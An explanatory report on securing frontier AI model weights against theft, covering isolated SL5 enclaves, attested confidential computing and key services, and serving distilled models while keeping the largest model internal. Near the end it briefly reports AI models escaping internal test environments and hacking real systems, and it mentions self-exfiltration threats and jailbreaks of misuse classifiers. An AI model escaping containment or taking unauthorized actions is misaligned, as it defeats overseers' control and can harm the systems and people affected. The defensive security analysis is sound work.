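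Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less data out of the enclave. The enclave could combine many results into one, or remove the "thinking" text that many models write before their final answer. If nine-tenths of the output were thinking text, the 15 hours would become about six days. The protected model could also write only a general plan for an experiment and leave weaker models outside the enclave to carry it out. These methods suit a research group better than a public service, whose customers need complete answers. They concede that a cap works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave, and that a developer would otherwise need a different protection.

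The cap works best with few sites. If the cap on each enclave made copying all the weights take a year, a thief who had broken into ten enclaves could copy a different tenth from each and have the whole model in about five weeks.

### Links between sites

Staff would carry weights between enclaves on encrypted disks. This could be workable for a company that only serves a model, because the weights change only when it releases a new version. It would be much harder for a company that trains one model at several sites, because the machines normally exchange large updates all the time. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They mention a speculative alternative in which the sites exchange training updates by disk once a day.

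The rest of the SL5 Network may use encrypted links between buildings. The traffic must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose it. When enclave traffic leaves a Red Zone, its cable must also run through hardened pipes with alarms, even though the data is encrypted. The US rules that the authors started from require such pipes only for unencrypted traffic. The authors are still unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand a leading state, and they have asked other experts for evidence.

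### Long lead times and unsolved problems

The first version of the standard covers only measures that take years to prepare. A company can tighten its software settings in a few weeks, but it cannot easily shield a data centre that is already standing. Chip designers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory, so AI developers need to ask for them years in advance. For example, the standard requires accelerators that keep other software out of their memory themselves, while Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the server's main processor to do this. Developers would also need time to vet their staff and set up a programme for catching spies among them.

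The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which may be too late. The standard cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. If Amodei is right, the situation the standard was written for will arrive by early 2028.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. They doubt that private companies can keep out a state's agents without the government's help, because companies can check a job applicant's past only through lawfully accessible private sources. They also question the value of having the company's own head of security certify its buildings. Finally, they plan measures against a model that tries to copy itself out of the building, but have not yet written any specifically for that case.

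Screening prompts is another unsolved problem for serving. The standard requires a developer to hold all outside data, including prompts, in a separate area until software has screened it for attempts to manipulate the model. According to the standard, the best screening methods available cannot stop a sophisticated attacker. A popular service receives an enormous number of prompts from strangers, so opening an enclave to the public would be risky even with a generous cap on outgoing data.

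### Whether companies would accept such isolation

A sceptic can object that no AI company will ever work in this way, and much of the evidence comes from the Task Force's own leader. In a May talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that US security clearances are too slow for the industry, and that the strict separation of information usual in secret government programmes would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive. A large share of their technical staff are not US citizens, and leading engineers do not want to move to the desert to be near an isolated data centre. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues found similar problems in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which says that protecting the ideas behind a model from highly capable states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

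There are also commercial reasons for doubt. Anthropic relieved its shortage of computing capacity in 2026 by taking over a competitor's data centre within a month, which a company that used only purpose-built sites could not have done. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, explains that market forces will not solve the problem because a developer that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that do not, and suffers only part of the damage from an attack. If a foreign state hid a flaw in a model for use in a future war, for example, the developer's peacetime profits would be unaffected.

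The Task Force replies that it is not asking anyone to work at SL5 today. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group's mission as creating the option of SL5, which a developer could activate within three to six months of deciding to. The later standard allows six months. Until then, a developer could keep serving customers from rented machines while it prepared a building, ordered suitable chips and vetted staff. Nevo makes the same case to the US government, and argues that having the tools ready does not in itself slow AI progress. The standard also partly accommodates engineers who will not move to a remote site, who could work in the SL5 Network from a specially built office in San Francisco.

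This is a good answer to the complaint about lost productivity, since a company would lose productivity only once it judged the danger to be great enough. But the company would still have to pay for the building in advance. It would also have to decide whether to isolate its best model just when that model had become most useful and competitors were close behind. And if a developer has already spread a model over thousands of machines belonging to other companies, moving it to an SL5 site protects it only if nobody has already copied it. The option is therefore most valuable for a new model that the developer has never served widely.

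In 2025, Thiergart also listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5. RAND's design suggests it can, for a limited group of users who will accept slow updates and a narrow connection.

### Proposals for government help

If companies will not build isolated sites on their own, the government could pay for them. Nevo proposes that US agencies begin by studying what an SL5 data centre would need and whether they could convert an existing one. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would then support small pilot sites that run models but do not do the main part of their training. The pilots would test the technology, train staff and run sensitive work for government clients. In an emergency, they could also house a model that turned out to be critical only after it was trained.

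Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with private organisations, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo also wants American intelligence and cyber agencies to attack important AI systems every quarter, using methods that commercial security testers cannot copy, and to make the owners fix the weaknesses they find. A developer using a government-owned site would have to trust another outside operator, but that operator would have far more experience of guarding secrets than a cloud company.

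Other proposals concern incentives and rules. Thiergart suggested offering cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, to companies that reach a given Security Level. RAND has outlined four ways to oversee the security of AI developers:

- a standard that the government enforces on developers of high-risk models
- a programme that authorises developers to supply federal agencies
- an industry consortium that certifies its members
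- self-regulation, with the government contributing intelligence and technical advice

The programme for federal suppliers would fit RAND's data centre best, because the agencies that need such protection would pay for it. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) rejects the voluntary approach and argues that Washington must treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility. The government's own technical work is at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft, covers threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, and offers basic recommendations.

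### Adoption so far

No AI developer has announced adopting either design, and RAND was still calling for prototypes in August 2026. Nevo writes that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were just completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might have begun on SL4. Companies do not publish their levels, so this was a personal judgement.

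Some of the people who would have to build such sites helped write the standard for them. The standard thanks Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who defended the company's use of cloud hosts against Habryka, and the security chiefs of OpenAI and of Fluidstack, Anthropic's data centre partner. It adds that being thanked does not imply endorsement.

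## The case for attested hardware on other companies' machines

A developer that rents machines from other companies has to trust their staff and executives, and one that keeps its model at a few isolated sites gives up most of the capacity it could rent. Supporters of confidential computing argue that developers can avoid both problems. If the chips prevent a machine's owner from reading the weights, a developer can send them to any operator with suitable chips, even a competitor. It then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and whoever controls the key, instead of the operator.

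### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose a developer wants to run a 1 TB model on a rented server with eight Nvidia GPUs. It begins by encrypting the weights, usually with two keys. The first key encrypts the weights, and the second encrypts the first key and stays in the key service. The developer can then send the encrypted weights and the encrypted first key over ordinary networks and keep them in cloud storage, because a thief could not use them without the second key.

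The rented server starts a protected virtual machine. The server's main processor, an Intel or AMD model with the necessary features, encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software cannot access. The hardware also computes a hash of the software that the virtual machine loads as it starts. This short fingerprint, called a measurement, changes if anyone alters the software.

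The processor and the GPUs then sign reports of what they are running. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. The checking software sends the GPU a random number, which the GPU includes in its report so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The GPU signs the report with a key that it creates at start-up. A second key, which Nvidia builds into each chip at the factory, certifies the first.

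A verifier checks that the certificates lead back to the manufacturer and that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them. It also checks that every measurement matches a list of values for genuine firmware and drivers. The verifier does not have to belong to the cloud company. In Google's Confidential Space service, customers can have Intel check the reports before anyone releases a key, according to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026).

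If the reports pass, the key service decrypts the key to the weights and sends it to the virtual machine. The host relays this message, so the key service encrypts it to keep the host from reading the key. It uses a temporary public key that the virtual machine created earlier and put in its signed report. Only the virtual machine has the matching private key, so only it can decrypt the message. It then decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPUs.

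NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that this exchange normally happens only once, at start-up, so it does not delay individual requests. The drawback is that a machine that passes the check keeps the key even if researchers later find a flaw in its software.

Attestation shows which software is running, but that software may still let administrators into the machine. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine with full privileges. The machine would still pass attestation, because it is running the expected software. In their system, the key service releases the key only to the model-serving application, and only after checking it separately. They also disable the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's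 memory. In tests with a small Llama model, these steps caused no measurable slowdown beyond that of the protected virtual machine.

### What stays protected while the model runs

On attested machines, the copies of the weights on disk stay encrypted, and the processor encrypts the copies in main memory. Of the 37,500 copies in the earlier example, only the 12,500 in GPU memory would be unencrypted.

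The GPU's hardware blocks the host from reading that memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists several other routes that Nvidia closes. The GPU disables a debugging port and turns off performance counters that could reveal what a program is doing. It also restricts the server's management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians control the machine remotely. The controller can still read basic information about the GPU's health but cannot access a customer's data.

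The weights pass through a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the host can read, on their way from main memory to the GPU. The virtual machine encrypts them before they enter the buffer, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival. Each message carries a tag that reveals any tampering. Both ends also count the messages, so a message that is recorded and resent fails the check. Some newer combinations of processor and GPU can encrypt the link directly, which is faster because it avoids the extra copying.

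Whether traffic between GPUs is encrypted depends on their generation. In an eight-GPU Hopper server, the GPUs exchange data unencrypted. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt this traffic for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, although users with B200 servers had to wait for a later driver, according to a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* The Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. While a model is answering requests, its GPUs mostly exchange intermediate results, so an eavesdropper on these links would threaten users' privacy more than the weights, except when the software moves weights between GPUs.

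A copy that spans several servers, like the 96-chip DeepSeek deployment described earlier, also sends data across the data centre's network. The architecture in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* does not protect this traffic, so the developer has to encrypt it separately.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists other gaps. The design does not protect against flaws in the program that runs the model, a corrupt administrator of the key service, or physical attacks. Physical attacks matter for Habryka's argument about Anthropic's hosts because Habryka assumed a team with unlimited physical access. The host can still switch off the machine or cut its network connection.

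### The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic

The 2025 paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic covers the whole system around the chips. The system involves three parties: the model's owner, the user who sends it data, and the company that provides the machines. Each party treats the other two as possible attackers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also assume an attacker controls everything outside the protected environment, including the network, the storage and the rest of the host machine.

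Protecting weights and protecting user data are separate goals, and a system may achieve only one of them. If the cloud company decrypts users' prompts before passing them to the protected environment, it can read the prompts but not the weights. Protecting the prompts as well requires encrypting them from the user's device to the protected environment.

The owner of the weights needs assurance that only a program it has authorised can read them. It must also be able to check where that program sends them, so that no copy ends up in a log or on an outside disk. The same guarantees cover the model's architecture. For models that need SL4 or SL5, the developer may even want to prevent its own staff from accessing the weights, starting with the first stage of training. The guarantees apply only while the model is answering requests, so a carelessly stored backup could still expose both the weights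 and the architecture.

The program that reads the weights need not be secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a loader that works with many models and contains no secrets, so all the parties can inspect its source code. They also need to know that the version running on the machines was built from that code, since whoever builds it could add a hidden function. One solution is a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the code gets an identical file, so each party can build its own copy and compare it with the one in use.

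#### Accelerators without protection of their own

Some accelerators can attest to their own state and decrypt the weights. If the key goes straight to such an accelerator, the server's processor handles only encrypted data and needs no protection of its own. In other designs, such as the Nvidia one above, the processor decrypts the weights in its own protected environment, then encrypts them again for the accelerator.

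Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe two ways to use an accelerator that has no such features. The first uses the processor or hypervisor to let only the protected program reach the accelerator. For example, the hardware can reserve certain processor cores for that program and set aside a region of the accelerator's memory that the program can write to but not read. The second treats the entire virtual machine, including the attached accelerator, as the protected environment. This is simpler, but an attacker can then look for flaws in a whole operating system.

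The weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted in both cases, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that the approach is not completely secure. The accelerator still needs some protections, such as isolated memory and a way to turn off debugging.

#### Where to keep the key

A developer can run the key service in three places:

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
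| The developer's account at the cloud company that runs the machines | Easiest to set up | The cloud company, or a thief with the developer's administrator account, could change the rules and decrypt the weights |
| The developer's own machine elsewhere | The cloud company cannot change the rules | The developer has to build a secure key service, check the reports correctly and protect a connection over an outside network |
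| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves it | Difficult to build, partly because some protected machines have no permanent storage |

The first option offers little protection if the developer is worried about the cloud company itself. An executive who wanted the weights could have the company use the key service to decrypt a stored copy, without breaking the chips' protection. RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively call for the third option.

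For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. This could work well for a fleet that seldom changes, but a deployment that starts new replicas throughout the day would have to keep the key service online most of the time.

#### Risks that remain

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish flaws in the components, which every customer inherits, from mistakes the developer makes when combining them. The first group includes faults in the processor or accelerator, backdoors that an attacker planted at the manufacturer, and advances in breaking encryption. A stolen signing key would be especially serious because it would let an attacker forge attestation reports for machines with no protection.

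Mistakes in building the system can be just as damaging. If the key service accepts a machine in debug mode, the machine's operator can watch the program run and probably extract the weights. If a developer replaces a faulty program but doesn't withdraw the old version's access to the key, an attacker can start the old version and exploit the flaw to get the weights. A hacker who takes over the computers that build the program could insert code that sends the weights out of every machine that runs it.

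Attestation therefore moves much of the risk from thousands of rented servers to a small number of systems that the developer can guard directly. These systems need very heavy protection, because a thief who controls the key service or the build computers could decrypt every copy of the weights.

### Deployments in late 2026

Google's arrangement for Gemini is the clearest public example of a leading developer using these methods to protect its own weights. Google Distributed Cloud lets customers run Google's services in their own buildings. In August 2025 it offered Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro with confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Google and Nvidia say this protects the model as well as users' prompts, according to IT-Online.

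At first, the machines could still be Google's, because the version of the product with no outside connection runs on hardware that Google supplies. In April 2026, Google began a preview of its latest Gemini Flash models on hardware that customers own (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). The hosting company Cirrascale also runs Gemini on servers that it or its customers own. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that this was "the actual model" and "completely outside of Google" (*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*).

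In other large deployments, companies mainly promise to protect users' data. In June 2026, Apple announced that it would run part of Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for its devices, on Google's machines. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that Apple had not used another company's data centres for the service before. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* repeats the service's existing rules, which forbid privileged access while requests are running and let outside researchers verify the company's privacy commitments. NVIDIA says Google helped build the models that run there. Apple therefore has less reason to hide their weights from Google than Anthropic would.

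| System | Whose machines | What its makers promise to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Google's, customers' or Cirrascale's | Google's model and users' data |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Google's | Users' data |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google's | Users' data |
| Cohere's Model Vault | Cohere's or a cloud company's | Customers' data, from both Cohere and the cloud company |
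| Corvex's Secure Model Weights | Third-party clouds | The developer's weights |

In September 2026 Google added long-term memory to Private AI Compute, which Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) presents as a privacy feature. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere, a Canadian developer, announced its protection the same month and plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can check it for leaks. Tinfoil, a smaller company, runs every model it serves on protected hardware (Tinfoil, 2026).

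Most of these systems could also protect weights, but whether they do depends largely on who controls the key to the weights. If the operator has that key, or can read the weights before they reach the protected machine, the hardware protects users but not the weights.

Products designed specifically to protect weights are newer. Corvex, a cloud company, launched Secure Model Weights in March 2026 for developers who use other companies' machines, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds*. In September the security company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for stating which hardware and software may receive a model's key. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that these conditions are distributed alongside the model and that permission has to stay current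 as software changes. The public demonstration used made-up reports instead of reports from real chips, according to Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), so it tests the rules but not the hardware.

### The economic claim

The economic argument is that a developer that does not have to trust a machine's owner can rent from whoever offers the best price. Google, for example, sells protected virtual machines with Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs in every region where it sells the unprotected version. It also offers them as spot capacity, which it rents out at a discount and may take back at short notice. A developer that had to vet each site could hardly use spot capacity for secret weights, but a key service can check each new machine automatically.

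Attestation could help Anthropic in its agreement with SpaceX. Anthropic had little time to vet the staff at Colossus, and attestation would have reduced the harm that most of them could do. It would also make leaving easier, because the files on disk would already be encrypted and the chips destroy their memory keys when a protected virtual machine shuts down. Anthropic could stop releasing keys and shut down the virtual machines, although someone might keep the encrypted files in the hope of decrypting them years later.

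NVIDIA extends the argument to servers in customers' own buildings. A bank that refuses to send its records to an AI company could run the company's model on its own servers, without either side seeing the other's secrets. NVIDIA says the bank would rely less on per-request pricing and could predict its costs better. The developer would gain a customer without buying the chips. Gururaj (2026), in *Confidential AI is Inevitable When Model Providers Want to Protect Their Weights*, likewise expects that the ability to distribute models without losing control of them will shape the next stage of the industry. Gururaj's employer, Fortanix, supplies software for NVIDIA's design, and NVIDIA sells the chips, so both companies profit if developers accept the argument.

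The saving also depends on how much the protection slows the model down, which NVIDIA says is very little. A developer also still has to trust its host to keep the machines running. SpaceX, for example, could end its agreement with Anthropic even if it could not read Anthropic's weights.

The case is weaker when the host also designs the chips. To read weights on Nvidia GPUs in its own building, SpaceX would need to find a flaw in Nvidia's protection or a way around it. Google's TPU 8tx is a new accelerator that offers confidential inference, according to *What’s new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026), but a developer that rents it would be relying on Google's chips to protect the weights from Google. Amazon's Trainium machines, on which Anthropic already serves Claude, raise the same problem.

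## The case for serving smaller models and keeping the largest inside

Isolated sites and attested hardware protect weights but add some cost. A developer can instead keep its most valuable weights off public serving machines. It trains a very large model for its own use, has that model help train a smaller one, and sells access only to the smaller one. The smaller model also costs less to serve because it needs fewer chips for each customer.

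### How a large model teaches a smaller one

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Ordinary training compares those probabilities with the token that follows in the text. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", training adjusts the weights so that "Canberra" becomes more likely after the first five words.

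A student also learns from the teacher's probabilities. A good teacher might give "Canberra" 90 percent, "a" 4 percent and "Sydney" half a percent. These figures show how plausible each alternative is, so the student learns more from each sentence than it would from the text alone. The training program combines both lessons in one penalty, called the loss, which it tries to reduce:

loss = w × (gap between the student's and the teacher's probabilities) + (1 − w) × (gap between the student's probabilities and the actual next token)

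The number w sets the balance between the two. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a version in which the balance changes during training.

A developer can also have the teacher write solutions, programs or conversations, and train the student on them like any other text. The student gets less information from each token this way, but the method requires only the teacher's answers, so outsiders can use it too.

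Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick with a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, as its teacher. Behemoth has nearly two trillion parameters and uses 288 billion of them for each token. Maverick has 400 billion and uses 17 billion. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used, so Maverick needs about one-seventeenth as much. At one byte per parameter, Behemoth would need two of the eight-chip B200 servers in the earlier example, while one server could hold three copies of Maverick.

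A company that served Maverick instead of its teacher, Behemoth, could handle the same traffic with far fewer machines, and none of them would hold Behemoth's weights. Lower prices might attract more traffic, in which case the fleet would shrink less or even grow, but it would still hold only Maverick's weights. Meta published those weights, but the engineering would be the same for a company that wanted to keep its weights secret.

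### Models that developers have held back

A developer might withhold a large model because it costs too much to run, because customers could misuse it, or because wide deployment would make it easier to steal. In public, developers have mostly talked about cost and misuse.

When Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025, it said that it was not releasing the model yet because training was still under way. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, soon reported that engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. TechCrunch's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness — that may be changing* cites a later New York Times report that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed it because of disappointing results, and that testing stopped when the company set up a new AI lab. Behemoth shows that a company can use a model as a teacher without selling it, though Meta does not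 seem to have planned this.

Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company gave access to a small number of partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. The company added that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required these limits.

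Cost was also a problem. In March, a misconfigured publishing system had exposed drafts of Anthropic's announcement, which described the model as "very expensive for us to serve", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Anthropic intended to make it much more efficient before any general release.

The limited release also kept the weights in fewer places, although not entirely inside Anthropic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) lists the model as available only to approved customers and in a single region, Northern Virginia. Amazon therefore held the weights, or at least could run the model, but did not have to prepare it for customers around the world.

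This arrangement lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners, both at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. In November it cut the price by another 20 percent for version 5.2, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). High serving costs delayed the wide release of a very large model by only a few months.

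Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Classifiers block the public from using its full ability in cybersecurity and biology. These are separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests, and when one flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifiers would not restrict a thief who copied the weights from a public serving machine. Anthropic's main way of preventing misuse therefore leaves its largest publicly known model as exposed to theft as any other model it sells.

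Whether the classifiers are strong enough is a separate dispute. Anthropic said outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak (a general way around the classifiers), although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people can easily get around the safeguards, Fable could pose the same risk that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5. The US government restricted both models that June, and Anthropic temporarily suspended access.

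In November 2026 Anthropic began withholding models again. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring and controls.

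Amodei announced a delay in training at the same time. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic will wait at least six weeks before training its next model, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). The delay gives the company time to protect future weights better, but does not remove existing weights from serving machines.

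OpenAI has also released models to selected partners first and slowed some releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Like Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview, this temporarily limits who can use a model. But to prevent theft, a developer would have to keep its largest model off public machines for as long as the weights were worth stealing.

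### How close a cheaper model comes

The strategy works commercially only if the smaller model is good enough to sell. In Anthropic's current range, Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, which belongs to the Mythos class. The leaked drafts described that class as larger than the Opus models of the time. The scores below, from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, show how close a cheaper model can come to the best one, whether or not its developer used distillation to train it.

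| Test | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Opus score as a share of Fable's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 87.2% | 89.3% | 98% |
| Programming (FrontierCode 2.0) | 45.5% | 49.1% | 93% |
| Expert exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 67.7% | 74.2% | 91% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 42.5% | 51.4% | 83% |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 58.7% | 74.6% | 79% |
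| Controlling a simulated robot (RoboDojo) | 39.4% | 64.9% | 61% |
| Remote freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 21.3% | 41.3% | 52% |

The cheaper model nearly matches the more expensive one at computer use and programming, but completes only about half as many freelance projects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, similarly finds Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks.

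A large model's lead may also be short. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, notes that Opus 5.5 came out a few weeks after Fable 5.1 and costs 60 percent less per token. It scored higher than Fable 5.1 on almost every test, according to Anthropic's own figures. A customer without access to Fable 5.1 would have had to wait only a few weeks for something about as good.

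These results also weaken the security case. If Opus 5.5 can do most of what Fable 5.2 can, a thief could settle for Opus 5.5. Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5 scores 81.3 percent on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, against 89.6 percent for Mythos 5.2. An intelligence service would therefore lose little by stealing the cheaper model if it wanted a hacking tool, but more if it wanted a model for long research projects, where the gap is wider. Keeping the largest model inside does more to protect a research lead than to stop dangerous skills from spreading.

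A developer could try to widen the gap by leaving hacking and dangerous biology out of what the smaller model learns from the larger one. But many hacking skills also help a model write and repair ordinary software, so customers would probably notice the loss.

### Customers who want the strongest model

A developer that sells only its second-best model has to compete with other companies' best. Anthropic's results allow a direct comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, or both on ten tests. With Fable 5.2 on sale, a competitor leads on only one of the ten, which covers business workflows. If Anthropic sold nothing stronger than Opus 5.5, competitors would lead on four, and on a fifth under one of its two scoring methods.

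Customers do switch providers. 字母榜's *Opus 5.5来了！性能赶超Fable，成本低至40%* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, cites a Reuters report that Astra had begun to win back business customers in September and that Anthropic was considering an early release in response. Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 at 40 percent of Astra's price per token. It competed on price as well as ability, as a company that kept its largest model inside would always have to.

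Serving the largest model also ties up scarce chips. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to pay for usage separately until the company had enough capacity. A developer that served only smaller models could give more people access with the same chips.

The November pause did not seem to alarm investors. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is weak evidence, since Fable 5.2 had been on sale for only three weeks and the company was still selling its strongest announced model. Investors might react differently if Anthropic had nothing to match a competitor's new release.

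The pressure would be lower if all the leading developers held back. Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or release of models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Under such a rule, a developer that kept its largest model inside would lose fewer customers, because its competitors would have to do the same.

### Copying a model through its answers

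Outsiders can use distillation against the developer by sending a served model many questions and training their own model on the answers, without access to the weights. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that US security agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic had earlier reported large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities for competing models.

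The answers are cheap compared with the cost of training a frontier model. At Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, a training set of ten billion tokens would cost

10,000 × $20 = $200,000,

plus the cost of the questions. RAND's figure for training GPT-4, by comparison, was $78 million. The buyer would still need a capable model to start from and chips to train it on, and would see only the text of the answers, without the probabilities that a developer's own student learns from. The result would normally be weaker than the original.

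Vetted staff, shielded buildings and attested chips do nothing to stop competitors from learning from a model's answers, because those answers leave through the same route as any customer's. If the developer keeps its largest model inside, competitors cannot question it directly and can learn from it only through the student. How much they learn depends on how good the student is, and a developer that wants to sell the student has a strong incentive to make it very good.

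Anthropic applies the same idea to individual requests. When a classifier judges that a request to Fable 5 is part of a distillation attempt, Opus 4.8 answers it, so the suspected copier learns from a weaker model. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. In early data, all of Fable 5's classifiers combined intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, so rerouting rarely affects ordinary customers. However, rerouting fails when a copier's questions look like those of a normal business.

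Copying a model through its answers at least takes time and leaves records, whereas someone stealing the weights has to succeed only once. A distiller has to open accounts and send millions of requests, any of which may expose the copying, and the developer can close the accounts before the copying is finished.

### The largest model still runs inside the company

A model kept from customers can still be spread across thousands of machines. Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs, or 4,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and every server held at least part of the weights.

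Teaching a student also takes a lot of computing. For each token it reads, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter in use. Llama 4's training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens, so running all of it through Behemoth once would take about

2 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 17 trillion trillion operations.

Meta got 390 trillion operations a second from each GPU while training Behemoth. At that speed, the extra work would keep all 32,000 GPUs busy for about 16 days. Meta avoided most of it by distilling Maverick during pre-training, the main stage of training, and ran Behemoth separately only for data it added later. A developer that makes a new student from a finished teacher every few months would need to keep the teacher's weights loaded on a sizeable group of machines.

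A developer's staff also want to use its best model. Anthropic employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. In a later risk report, Anthropic described heavy internal use for coding, generating data and other autonomous work. As AI takes on more of a developer's research, the server fleet for internal use could come to rival the public one in size, and some of it may be in data centers run by other companies.

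Internal machines are nevertheless easier to protect. They do not need to be near customers on several continents, and the company can decide in advance how many copies of the model it needs. It also knows everyone who sends the model a request. The SL5 Task Force's staff-only enclaves rely on these advantages. A developer could keep its best model in such enclaves and run the models it sells on cheap capacity elsewhere, without having to send its public traffic through a low-bandwidth outgoing connection.

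Serving smaller models while keeping the largest inside loses much of its benefit if staff can use the largest model from ordinary laptops connected to the company's whole network. Someone who broke into an employee's account could then query the model, and might find a way from there to the machines that hold it.

The model itself may also be a threat. Before giving staff wide access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing whether the model might damage its internal systems. It had never held such a review before. CyberScoop reports that during the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal. A developer that keeps its most capable hacking model for its own staff runs it on the same network as its most valuable secrets, unless it has first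 built something like the Task Force's enclaves.

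## Whether more copies and operators mean more risk of theft

Each of the four approaches rests on a guess about how much danger comes with every extra copy of the weights and every extra company that holds them. The simplest estimate treats each holder as a separate chance of theft. If the holders have chances p₁, p₂ and so on of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

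1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

For six operators at 1 percent each, this gives

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9 percent,

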